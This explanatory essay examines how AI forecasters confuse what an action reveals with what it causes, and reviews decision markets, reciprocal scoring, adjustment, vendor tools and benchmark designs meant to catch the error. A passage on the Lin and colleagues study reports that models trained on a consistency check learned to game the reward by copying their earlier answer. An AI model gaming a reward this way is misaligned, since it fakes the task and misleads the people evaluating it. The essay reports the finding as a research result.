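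Even when a correct forecast exists, the Brier score may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, restated here in terms of grants. Project A has a 50% chance of success, project B has a 25% chance, and the funder backs whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the funder backs A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the funder backs B and the expected score is about 0.19, which is better (lower) because B's result is easier to predict. The funder ends up with the worse project, and nobody checks the false 20% because A isn't funded. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out this kind of problem in general.

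They offer several ways to fix this. One is to base the forecaster's reward on how well the decision turns out, so that misleading the funder no longer increases the reward. Some wrong forecasts would still get the same reward as the right one, because they lead to the same decision. If the best action is always better than the others by at least some known amount, adding an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount ensures that only the right forecast for that action gets the highest reward.

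Another method removes the advantage of easy questions by estimating p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, and subtracting it. The estimate requires at least two comparable cases of each action that occurs, so the method can't work for a single national pause.

Rewarding good decisions would reverse the perverse incentive in the AI law example, where the Brier score favours saying 61%. Suppose the minister relies only on the forecast, and the forecaster loses money if the damage happens. Saying 61% would make the minister reject the law and leave the risk at 8.0% instead of 6.4%, so the forecaster would do better by giving the true effect. But such a small difference would affect forecasters' pay reliably only over thousands of similar decisions. The reward also works only if the minister relies on the forecast alone, because a shock the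 minister knows about would become a confounder again.

### Would a careful reader notice?

Written reasoning can expose the error. Opus 5 explained that a pause would probably follow a shock, and anyone who read that would know not to blame the pause for the damage. AIRO's models also submit a short rationale and their main sources with each forecast. A reader who sees only the factor of 1.42 gets none of this reasoning, and the median of four forecasts comes with no rationale of its own. Under Abaluck's proposal, the evaluators would publish only their probabilities and give regulators sealed explanations. That would protect the labs' secrets but prevent outsiders from spotting the mistake.

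At least one reader did notice the problem, and described it on Astral Codex Ten with the example of advising the Democrats on whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. An AI forecaster might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50%, because it assumes the party would choose a socialist only in an economic crisis, which voters would blame on the Republicans. It might do this even if Newsom would do better in any given state of the economy. After seeing a draft of the post, FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts.

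Other experts have missed this error. In its report on the workshop, Metaculus wrote that warning shots leading to policy were a recurring theme, yet it treated the gap between 90% and 67% as the likely impact of a policy. In the Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, expert analysts usually accepted their AI agent's choice of outcome measure. Both cases suggest that expertise is not enough to catch the error, though neither measures how often people who read a forecast's reasoning would catch it.

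Fast AI forecasts could make the confusion easier to miss. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took FutureSearch's system five minutes. Hiring human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, and it involves a long conversation about what the client means. A good forecaster could use that conversation to find out whether "if" refers to evidence or to an action. A policymaker who types a question into an AI forecaster may skip that conversation, although a system could be built to ask which meaning is intended.

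Alexander thinks politicians would be hard to convince to act on AI forecasts, but that the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which are heavily involved in AI safety, would readily use them in policy and grantmaking. These groups would ask about treaties, pauses and safety laws, which are rare, need many parties to agree and often follow a scare.

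## How can a model be made to answer the causal question?

People who bet on policies were arguing about this problem long before AI could forecast. Most of the remedies now available for models are adapted from those bettors' remedies.

### Betting on decisions

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use conditional bets to choose between actions. A company deciding whether to fire its chief executive could open two markets on its future share price. Bets in one count only if it fires him, and bets in the other count only if it keeps him. The company then compares the two prices. Hanson later called government by such markets "futarchy".

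dynomight's 2022 post objected that these prices are conditional probabilities, so they have all the problems of observational studies. Suppose everyone knows the chief executive is terrible, but a rumour says the company's new owner hates him and plans to fire him and then ruin the company out of spite. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true. The share price given a firing would be low, even though firing him would help.

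A later post by dynomight, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, led to an experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pays $1 for heads, and returns all bets on the other coin. A day before trading ends, everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

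Before that, A is the slightly better coin. But when a user of the prediction market website Manifold ran the experiment, traders bid B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. They had good reason to, because bets on B counted only if B was certain to land heads. If B turned out to be a tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A, and anyone who had bet on B would get their money back.

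Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agrees that such prices mislead, but blames the order of events: traders set a price, new information arrives, and the decision depends on that information. In the Manifold experiment, the price at the close was at least correct, because everyone knew the truth about B by then. dynomight also described a version in which the price is wrong right up to the decision. Each day, the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of closing the market and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing the coin. Either is equally likely to happen first, so a bet on B is worth

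0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74%

If the market closes first, the organiser therefore flips B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But by the same arithmetic, the market would price a coin with a 45% chance of heads at 62%, and would still rank it above A.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the market prices lack. Hanson's remedy is to let people who know what the decider knows trade in the market, and to announce, just before making the decision, that it is coming. If nobody knows when the decision will come, each possible moment can have its own market, with "wait" as one of the options.

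The Manifold newsletter calls the coin experiment contrived and compares it to a gerrymandered election. The AI law is a more natural example of the same problem. Anyone forecasting the law months ahead expects Congress to learn whether a shock has occurred before voting.

### Leaving a few decisions to chance

dynomight's 2022 post lists six fixes, and most are partial. Measuring the share price two years after the firing rules out the possibility that a falling price caused the firing, but does nothing about the spiteful owner. Counting bets only when an election is nearly tied makes the winner almost random, but a near-tie can itself cause trouble, such as riots.

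The fix that always works is to leave some decisions to chance. The decider promises to roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decider chooses however they like, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and the decider chooses by flipping a coin.

For the AI law, traders would need to consider only the worlds where a 20 is rolled. A coin decides in those worlds, so traders could infer nothing about shocks from whether the law passed, and the prices would equal the two interventional forecasts, 6.4% with the law and 8.0% without it. The minister could use those prices to decide the other 95% of the time, but the coin would lead to the worse option in about 2.5% of all decisions.

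Theorists have reached similar conclusions. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), no scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. For a market to reward honesty, the decision maker must sometimes take an action with a worse forecast, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains.

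Two proposals would reduce the harm from randomizing decisions. dynomight suggests taking an unpromising action only one time in ten and making the bets on it ten times larger, which leaves each trader's expected winnings unchanged. Hanson would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a decision market approves, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. If the decider also rejects some changes for reasons that traders don't know, the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random.

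No legislature will decide at random whether to pause AI training, and dynomight hopes NATO would never decide on a no-fly zone that way. Randomising also requires the decider's consent. In a discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, one contributor gives the example of predicting how a lawsuit by Apple would turn out, when nobody can commit Apple to deciding at random whether to sue. Randomising is much more practical for a foundation with hundreds of grant applications.

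It is easy to ask a model to suppose that a lottery imposed the pause, although nobody could score its answer.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts on questions that will never resolve. Its example is a mask mandate during the Covid-19 pandemic. A government is most likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths given a mandate. Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with all else equal at first. That leaves no time for a worsening epidemic to cause the mandate.

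Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good track records into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The forecasters can't coordinate, so an honest, careful estimate should be the best guess at what other careful people will say. But the scheme also has bad equilibria. For example, if everyone expects everyone else to answer zero without thinking, answering zero earns the most. The researchers argue that one forecaster who is known to work hard is enough to rule this out, provided that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer.

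An experiment tested the scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group competed for a prize based on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The first two groups were equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters. These were ordinary questions, so the experiment shows only that people rewarded for matching experts try about as hard as people rewarded for being right.

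In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated the causal effect of 13 policies on US deaths from Covid-19. The teams' rankings for 2020 correlated at 0.83. The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent hardly any. They ranked contact tracing and bans on large gatherings among the weaker measures, and later research supported this. But that research found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

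Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because they could share a mistake and the scoring would reward it. If every forecaster expects the others to treat the AI law as a sign of a shock, the answer that scores best is 61%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method to judge ways of reducing long-term risks, where such a mistake could go undetected for decades.

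The problem would be worse for AI forecasters. Two copies of Opus 5 would agree closely without doing any work, and different models learn from much the same text. Reciprocal scoring seems more useful for paying the human experts that models could be compared with.

A forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute raises a more basic objection in *Forecasting*, arguing that people who "hold all else equal" are hardly forecasting any more, because a world in which only the policy changes can never come about. Nobody could score a forecast for such a world.

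The objection is right about single events like the pause, but not about interventions in general, because randomised experiments routinely create this kind of world. "All else equal" also describes interventions poorly, since an intervention leaves the past unchanged but lets all its consequences follow. A forecaster who held those consequences fixed too would conclude that no policy has any effect.

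### Averaging over the possible causes

The same forecaster wishes there were a way to tell how much of a forecast rests on what the policy reveals about the world. Adjustment provides one. It asks for a separate forecast within each state of the confounders, then averages them using how likely each state is overall, as in the calculation that gave 6.4% for the AI law. With several confounders, z stands for one combination of their states:

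P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

To use this with a model, someone would ask it what could cause both the pause and the damage, how likely each cause is now, and how likely damage would be in each case, with and without the pause. A few lines of code can do the averaging. People at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested this approach to Alexander. They were less keen on simply telling a model to answer the causal question.

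Ten yes-or-no confounders have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Forecasting the outcome with and without the action for each combination takes 2,048 forecasts, and each combination also needs a probability. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask this of people, but expects it to add only a little to an AI's running costs. The cost depends on the forecaster, though. At the $8 that Astral Codex Ten paid for one FutureSearch forecast, 2,048 forecasts would cost about $16,000, approaching the price of human superforecasters.

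Accuracy is a bigger worry than cost. With ten confounders, the average combination has a probability below 0.1%, and models often give inconsistent answers to related questions asked separately. Listing only two or three major confounders may therefore work better.

But a short list can leave something out. Given that there has been no shock and Congress has passed a pause anyway, a model may infer a danger that the list doesn't cover, such as one described in a secret intelligence report. Its forecast for that branch would then be too high, for the same reason as the original 62%.

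Adjusting for the wrong variable can be just as harmful. Suppose the law works by raising the chance that labs test their models from 10% to 90%, and the chance of damage is 4% with testing and 10% without. The law then cuts the risk from 9.4% to 4.6%. But if a model adjusts for testing, the law appears to have no effect, because the risk is 4% for labs that test and 10% for labs that don't, with or without the law.

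dynomight's rule is to control for everything upstream of both the action and the outcome and for nothing downstream, which the post calls "usually hard and sometimes literally impossible". Using only facts settled before the action at least keeps out its consequences. One of the variables that Alexander suggests for forecasting the effect of an election on the economy is whether America is at war with Iran. A war under way on election day could be a confounder, whereas one that starts a year later could be the winner's doing.

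Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something like adjustment, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

For decision forecasts, FutureSearch gives its ordinary AI forecaster an extra paragraph of instructions, without diagrams or lists of variables. The paragraph begins "Imagine you are in the room with the decision maker" and explains that the decision is coming soon. The forecaster must treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count all of its consequences, including how other people react.

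According to FutureSearch, this works only under four assumptions:

- **Someone specific is deciding.** A single person qualifies, but a committee doesn't.
- **The decider supplies the context.** The forecaster can't add much without it.
- **The decision is soon.** Otherwise the forecaster has to predict how the world will change in the meantime, and that affects the decision.
- **The decision is hard to undo.** If Congress could pass the law next month instead, "no law" hardly describes a separate future.

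A pause enacted by Congress violates at least the first assumption. FutureSearch opened its announcement with this example and admitted at the end, "We didn't fix this example."

FutureSearch is less cautious about governments on its other pages. *Forecast a Decision* recommends the tool whenever someone, including a regulator or a government, decides whether the condition is met. But *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* uses tighter US export controls as an example condition for the ordinary conditional tool. Someone who wanted to know whether to tighten those controls could easily pick the wrong tool.

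FutureSearch's documentation page, *Decision*, lists another default that the announcement's paragraph doesn't spell out. Under this default, the forecaster should reason through causal mechanisms and never through what the choice would reveal. This instruction addresses the confusion most directly. But users who write their own assumptions replace all the defaults, and the page's sample assumptions, which cover publicity, other funders and timing, don't include it, so anyone who copies them may remove the main safeguard.

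FutureSearch's showcase is grantmaking, which fits the assumptions well. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee, explains that a donation is itself evidence of success, because the donor wouldn't have funded a project that looked likely to fail. FutureSearch compared 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding each. These are four of them:

| Organisation and full grant | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Full grant |
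|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, $1 million | 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce, $1.96 million | Two leading labs or safety institutes report using its tools in official tests | 21% | 31% |
| PauseAI US, $450,000 | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% | 15% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $171,000 | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 81% |

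The results look sensible. For example, Tarbell will probably succeed without a grant, so a grant raises its chances only slightly. But all 18 forecasts rise with funding, as they would if the forecaster still treated a grant as evidence that the recipient is promising. That could explain part of ControlAI's 31-point gain, but we can't tell how much from the table.

FutureSearch, which sells this tool, has published a track record for the underlying forecaster, but its announcement, grant study and documentation include no test of the causal forecasts. The announcement relies on the company's own reading of the forecaster's reasoning, which it says "appears to work as well as a great human forecaster". Matching a great human forecaster might not be enough, given how the experts at Metaculus's workshop treated the gap between two conditional forecasts.

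### When the forecaster knows the decider's reasons

The "tickle defence" in philosophy gives a good theoretical reason to ask the decider for context. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how likely each outcome is given that act. The theory seems to imply that Cheryl should avoid bananas. The defence is that her potassium deficiency can make her eat one only by making her want it, and she can feel that craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she has taken the craving into account, eating the banana is no further evidence of the deficiency, and the evidential and causal answers agree. Critics reply that people don't always know their own motives. A forecaster advising someone else knows even less about that person's motives, but the decider can tell it what they know. If the minister says that no shock has occurred, the forecast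 is 5% with the law and 6.5% without it, and even a forecaster who treats actions as evidence will see that the law helps. But the decider has to disclose everything relevant. If the minister doesn't mention a secret report they have seen, their choice is still evidence of its contents.

### Changing something and changing it back

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve causal reasoning, using a check they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In the catering problem, a model would work out Ravi's bill for 6 trays, then for 11, then for 6 again, and should return to $353.88.

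The check doesn't need an answer key. Lin and colleagues used it to filter answers by having a model retry until its first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. They also used it as a reward in training.

The experiments tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on school mathematics problems and short Python functions. On mathematics problems with an added "if" or an irrelevant detail, using the check for either training or filtering improved accuracy substantially, and training helped slightly more. The exception was Qwen on problems with irrelevant details, where the worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy more than the check raised it. Removing the examples solved this. On code with a counterfactual change, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original mathematics problems, accuracy was little or no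 higher than with worked examples alone, perhaps because the models had memorised many of those problems.

Training on the check also gives the model an incentive to cheat by repeating its first answer, which it can see when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues had to stop the training early to prevent this.

None of these problems has a confounder, and the check can't detect the confusion between evidence and effects. A forecaster would pass perfectly if it put the risk at 8% without the pause, 62% with it, and 8% again when asked to take the pause away. So would one that ignored the condition and gave 8% all three times. Training on executable counterfactuals has a similar limit, since it teaches a model to infer hidden facts but not when to refrain from inferring them.

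### Which methods have the most evidence?

The methods are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they make a forecaster answer the causal question, not by how easy they are to use.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomising some decisions | Mathematical proof, and the long record of randomised experiments | A way to use it on one-off national policies |
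| 2 | Stating the causal question and how the action comes about | Newer models' child-welfare code went from 23% to 100% correct | Tests on forecasts of policies |
| 3 | Adjustment | A proof that holds if the list of confounders is right | Any study of AI forecasters using it |
| 4 | Reciprocal scoring | A large experiment on ordinary questions, and one policy tournament | Tests against known effects, or with models |
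| 5 | Decision forecasts | The developer's own reading of the forecasts | Any published test |
| 6 | Double counterfactual consistency | Better answers to altered mathematics problems | Any reason to expect it to catch the confusion |

The order of the last two is debatable. Lin and colleagues published controlled experiments and FutureSearch didn't, but those experiments measured a different skill. Decision forecasts get some support from the evidence in the second row, because they too tell the model which question to answer. That evidence comes mainly from Zhang and Coston, whose hints also gave away part of the solution. Gui and Toubia's results suggest that wording may have a limited effect, since GPT-4o mini's errors stayed large even after they told it that prices were random.

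Nobody can randomise a pause, so a policymaker would have to combine the second and third methods. They could ask, "Suppose a pause took effect tomorrow, for reasons that tell us nothing about how dangerous AI is. How likely is a billion-dollar AI disaster over the following year, and how likely is it with no pause?" They could then ask what might cause both a pause and a disaster, and get forecasts for each case. The question needs careful wording, because "Suppose a pause passed without any shock" sounds similar but rules out a shock altogether. It would give 5% with a pause and 6.5% without one, instead of 6.4% and 8.0%.

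## What would a benchmark have to contain to reveal the confusion?

A test can reveal whether a model confuses evidence with effects only if it includes questions where the two have different correct answers and the tester knows both. The table compares the main existing tests against the five errors. The rows on revealed facts and vaccination come from a new version of ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues released in November 2026.

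| Test | Ignoring the condition | Giving the joint probability | Reading an action as evidence | Giving an effect for evidence | Discarding the observations | Answer key | Causes in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's old combination questions | Barely | No | No | No | No | One real outcome | No |
| Consistency checks | No | Yes, unless the condition is rare | No | No | No | None needed | No |
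| EvolveCast | Partly | No | No | No | No | Human forecasts | No |
| Freeciv with revealed facts | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1,000 replays | No |
| Simulated epidemics with vaccination | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1,000 replays | Yes |
| Randomised experiments | Yes | No | No | No | No | Noisy estimates | Only how people got the treatment |
| Child-welfare code | Yes | No | No | No | No | The right target | Only in the hints |
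| CLadder | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Exact calculation | Yes |
| Executable counterfactuals | No | No | No | No | Yes | Exact calculation | Yes |

Only CLadder can catch a model reading an action as evidence. But its questions have shortcuts, and they don't test forecasting.

### The closest benchmark so far

The new ForecastBench-Sim comes closest to filling this gap. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lowest reasoning settings available. They replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random seeds, so they could compare each forecast with how often the event happened rather than with a single outcome.

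In Freeciv, a model first forecast an event, such as a cease-fire between two civilisations. It then received one true fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a third civilisation had gained at least four cities, and forecast the event again. The correct second forecast is P(Y | X), the share of replays in which the event Y happened, among those in which the fact X held. When a fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But their forecasts moved by about 17 points on average, while the facts changed the true probability by only 7, and the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first.

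The epidemic questions used Starsim, a disease simulator. The models read about the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people and forecast new infections, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21. The campaign is an intervention, so these questions test P(Y | do(X)). Of the 23 models with complete results, 22 did better than they would have by repeating their no-vaccination forecasts. But nobody in the simulation decides whether to vaccinate, so the campaign isn't evidence of anything, and a model that treats actions as evidence would score no worse.

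Freeciv therefore tests P(Y) and P(Y | X), and Starsim tests P(Y) and P(Y | do(X)). No released benchmark appears to score the same language model on all three in the same world. However, twelve of the 400 Freeciv questions already reveal a change of government, and in the June version Lee and colleagues imposed one by editing saved games. A similar edit to the November games would supply the missing P(Y | do(X)) question.

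All 1,000 replays start from the same saved game, so anything settled before the save is identical in every replay, even if the model's report doesn't mention it. Suppose a neighbour gathered an army out of sight before the save. A forecaster who learns that a civilisation built walls should suspect an attack. But the army is there in every replay, with or without walls, so the walls are not evidence of it in the answer key. A benchmark can test for the confusion only if the common cause arises after the save, or if the replays start from many different saved games that fit the same report.

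### One world, three questions

In an invented item that would work, a neighbour may declare war on a civilisation after the save, and the civilisation may build walls by turn 90. The question is whether the civilisation will lose a city between turns 91 and 120.

| | Chance that it builds walls | Chance of losing a city with walls | Chance of losing a city without walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (40% likely) | 80% | 50% | 90% |
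| No war (60% likely) | 10% | 5% | 15% |

Walls make losing a city less likely in both rows, but civilisations mostly build them when they are at war. Those that build walls therefore lose a city more often (43%) than those that don't (25%). To measure the effect of walls, the tester has to impose them by editing the game. The civilisation would lose a city 23% of the time if it had walls in every game and 45% of the time if it never had them.

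Each error produces a different pattern of answers:

| Forecaster | No condition | Walls get built | Walls don't get built | Someone imposes walls | Someone prevents walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | 32% | 43% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Ignores the condition | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Gives the joint probability | 32% | 16% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| Reads an action as evidence | 32% | 43% | 25% | 43% | 25% |
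| Gives an effect for evidence | 32% | 23% | 45% | 23% | 45% |

Detecting the remaining error requires a counterfactual question. If the civilisation built no walls and lost a city, how likely is it that it would have lost one with walls? If walls never cause a loss, the answer is 44%, because the loss makes it more likely that there was a war. A forecaster who ignores the observations would say 23%. The tester could check the answer by rerunning the game with walls and the same random draws. That would be difficult in Freeciv, because the walls would probably change which events use which draws.

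Real answers won't match these patterns exactly, and a model that is bad at forecasting wars might forecast 43% for imposed walls by accident. Each world therefore needs a twin without the confounder, where the civilisation builds walls in 38% of games whether or not there is a war. Imposing or preventing walls still gives 23% and 45% in the twin, but the conditional forecasts are now 23% and 45% too. A model that treats actions as evidence would be right in the twin and wrong in the original, while a model that is bad at forecasting wars should make similar mistakes in both. The report must contain enough information to distinguish the two worlds, such as the rule computer players follow when deciding whether to build walls.

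Let D be the model's forecast with walls imposed minus its forecast with walls prevented. Then

confusion = (D in the original − D in the twin) / 40 points

The 40 points are the difference between the conditional gap in the original (43% − 25% = +18) and the true effect (23% − 45% = −22). The result is 1 for a model that always treats actions as evidence and 0 for a model that never does. A model that ignores conditions also gets 0, but its other answers would reveal this. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) separates the same two parts for models that forecast series of numbers. If such a model has perfectly learned the patterns in observed data, its response to a changed input is the true effect plus a confounding term. For the walls, that is −22 + 40 = +18.

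### Wording and controls

The benchmark should ask each question in several ways, including "if walls get built" and "if we build walls", with and without a sentence on how the decision is made. Without that sentence, either a causal or an evidential reading may be reasonable, and the test only shows which one the model uses. Adding it makes one answer correct, though not necessarily the one the verb suggests. For example, if "we" are generals who build walls whenever scouts report an army, our building walls is still evidence of war. A model that had only learned to give causal answers to questions containing "we" or "do" would get this wrong. Like Kong and Li's paired prompts, these questions keep the world the same and change only what the model has to estimate.

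An empty condition, which adds no information, shows how much a forecast moves just because someone asks again. Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had continued with no news. Forecasts moved by an average of 3 points, compared with 19 points on the same questions when the models were given a fact. The action questions need their own empty condition, such as "someone opened the saved game and changed nothing".

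The confounder should reverse the apparent effect in some worlds and exaggerate it in others, and in some worlds the action should do nothing. If the confounder always reversed the effect, a model could pass by always saying the opposite of what the correlation suggests. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with yes-or-no questions about which of two regions would have more infections. Predicting that the region ahead on day 20 would stay ahead was correct for all eight questions without vaccination, and predicting the opposite was correct for all eight with 90% of the leading region vaccinated. They left these questions out of their main results.

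Even the answer format can distort the results. In tests with Micropolis, a city-building game, the instructions used 0.65 as an example of a probability. When Lee and colleagues asked one question at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 24.5% of the time.

Rare conditions need many replays. A condition with a 1.5% chance, like the AI law, would hold in only about 15 of 1,000 replays, so the answer key would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using only facts that held in at least 100 replays, but that excludes the rare actions for which the confusion can be largest. A fast simulator such as Micropolis would help. It plays ten game years in about a tenth of a second, so one processor core could run 25,000 replays in about 46 minutes.

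Human forecasters should answer the same questions, because experts may make the same mistake. Each person should see only one kind of question about a given world, since seeing both would reveal the purpose of the test. Models can answer each question in a separate session. The Forecasting Research Institute could include such questions in its new superforecaster round, but it hasn't mentioned them in its announced plans.

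### How many worlds would it take?

Each pair of twins gives one measurement of the confusion, calculated from four forecasts: walls imposed and walls prevented, in each twin. If the errors in those forecasts are independent and typically e points, then detecting an average shift of g points in D takes about

n = 7.85 × 4e² / g²

pairs of worlds. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. In the walls example, a shift of 20 points means that the model is halfway to full confusion.

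| Average shift in D | Pairs needed if forecasts are typically 10 points off | Pairs needed if they are typically 34 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 90 |
| 10 points | 32 | 360 |
| 5 points | 126 | 1,450 |

In Freeciv, the models' forecasts were typically about 34 points off after the models learned a fact. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because a model that misjudges a world should make similar errors in all four forecasts, and these would partly cancel out.

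Adding worlds to a benchmark helps more than adding questions about the same world. Lee and colleagues' 400 Freeciv questions with revealed facts came from only eight games. Their estimate of how much the facts improved the forecasts was about six times as uncertain when they accounted for the small number of games as when they accounted only for randomness in the replays. If ten questions share a world and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 126 pairs in the table become about 350 paired questions from 35 pairs of worlds. A benchmark with a few hundred pairs could therefore detect a moderate confusion in a single model, while eight pairs would be enough only if the confusion was large and the forecasts were good. The models' answers would cost little, since all the Starsim answers from 24 models cost $41.

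### Why past events are a poor substitute

A test based on real events would be more convincing than one based on a game, but errors that models make in simulations can also occur when they forecast real data. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th-percentile forecasts at most 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded those forecasts 56% of the time, and in US measles records from 1928 to 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded them 82% of the time. Nobody has checked whether confusing evidence with effects carries over from simulations to real data too.

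Waiting for real events can take years, so researchers often ask models to forecast past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks only questions that can already be graded. If one is whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

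Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date became famous only in 2021. Models may also know about events after their official cut-off dates. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore knowledge from after a given date doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is from before that date.

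These problems get worse with conditional questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer the tester could verify by now, whatever it turned out to be. No pair of conditional questions meets that standard, because one of the two conditions was never met.

If a model's training data records which branch happened, it may also record why. Suppose a shock leads Congress to pass the AI law in 2027, and a tester later asks a model trained on those events to forecast as if it were 2026. The correct answers are 61% if the law passes and 6.4% if someone imposes it. A model that uses what its training data contains about the shock would answer 75% to both, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it treats actions as evidence.

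### Which conditional questions get a score

Scoring only the questions whose conditions came true is fair to each forecast of P(Y | X), because the forecast applies only if X happens. But it changes the mix of questions. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 conditional questions, half with conditions that have a 50% chance and half with conditions that have a 1.5% chance. About 250 questions from the first half will be scored, but only seven or eight from the second. About 97% of the scored questions would then have 50% conditions, and learning that such a condition is true can at most double the probability of Y.

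Conditions also come true together. One shock could bring a pause, export controls and emergency audits, and the tester might learn little more from twenty questions about them than from one. This correlation makes it easier to win by gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one winner of an evenly matched election and bases every other forecast on that guess. This strategy has a 50% chance of an excellent score, so it is more likely to top a leaderboard than reporting uncertainty honestly.

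Selecting questions by outcome is even worse. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Sebastian Lerch and others that scoring only the cases where an extreme event happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate its probability. Writing questions from old news risks this kind of selection, because events that happened get more coverage than events that didn't. Suppose a tester finds every law that preceded a disaster, but only a quarter of the laws that didn't. For a law like the one in the AI example, the answer with the best expected score would then be 86% instead of 61%.

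### What is under way

In 2017, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, proposed scoring counterfactual forecasts by rerunning simulated worlds. Forecasters would read reports of Civilization games played by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has taken up the idea with Freeciv and is preparing a new test of conditional forecasting, but Alexander doesn't say whether the test will include all three questions about the same games.

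Other researchers have built causal benchmarks for models that forecast series of numbers. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses data from known processes, so the exact effect of any intervention can serve as the answer key. The models have to infer the effects from past data. *DoTime* (2026) generates artificial worlds and measures the gap between a model's accuracy on interventions and its accuracy on observations. Two models trained without interventions had no gap, even when the researchers gave them the value that the intervention would set. A third model, trained on interventions, was 8 percentage points more accurate on them than on observations. Yet one of the models without a gap was the most accurate of the three on interventions, so a leaderboard based on that accuracy alone would have ranked it first.
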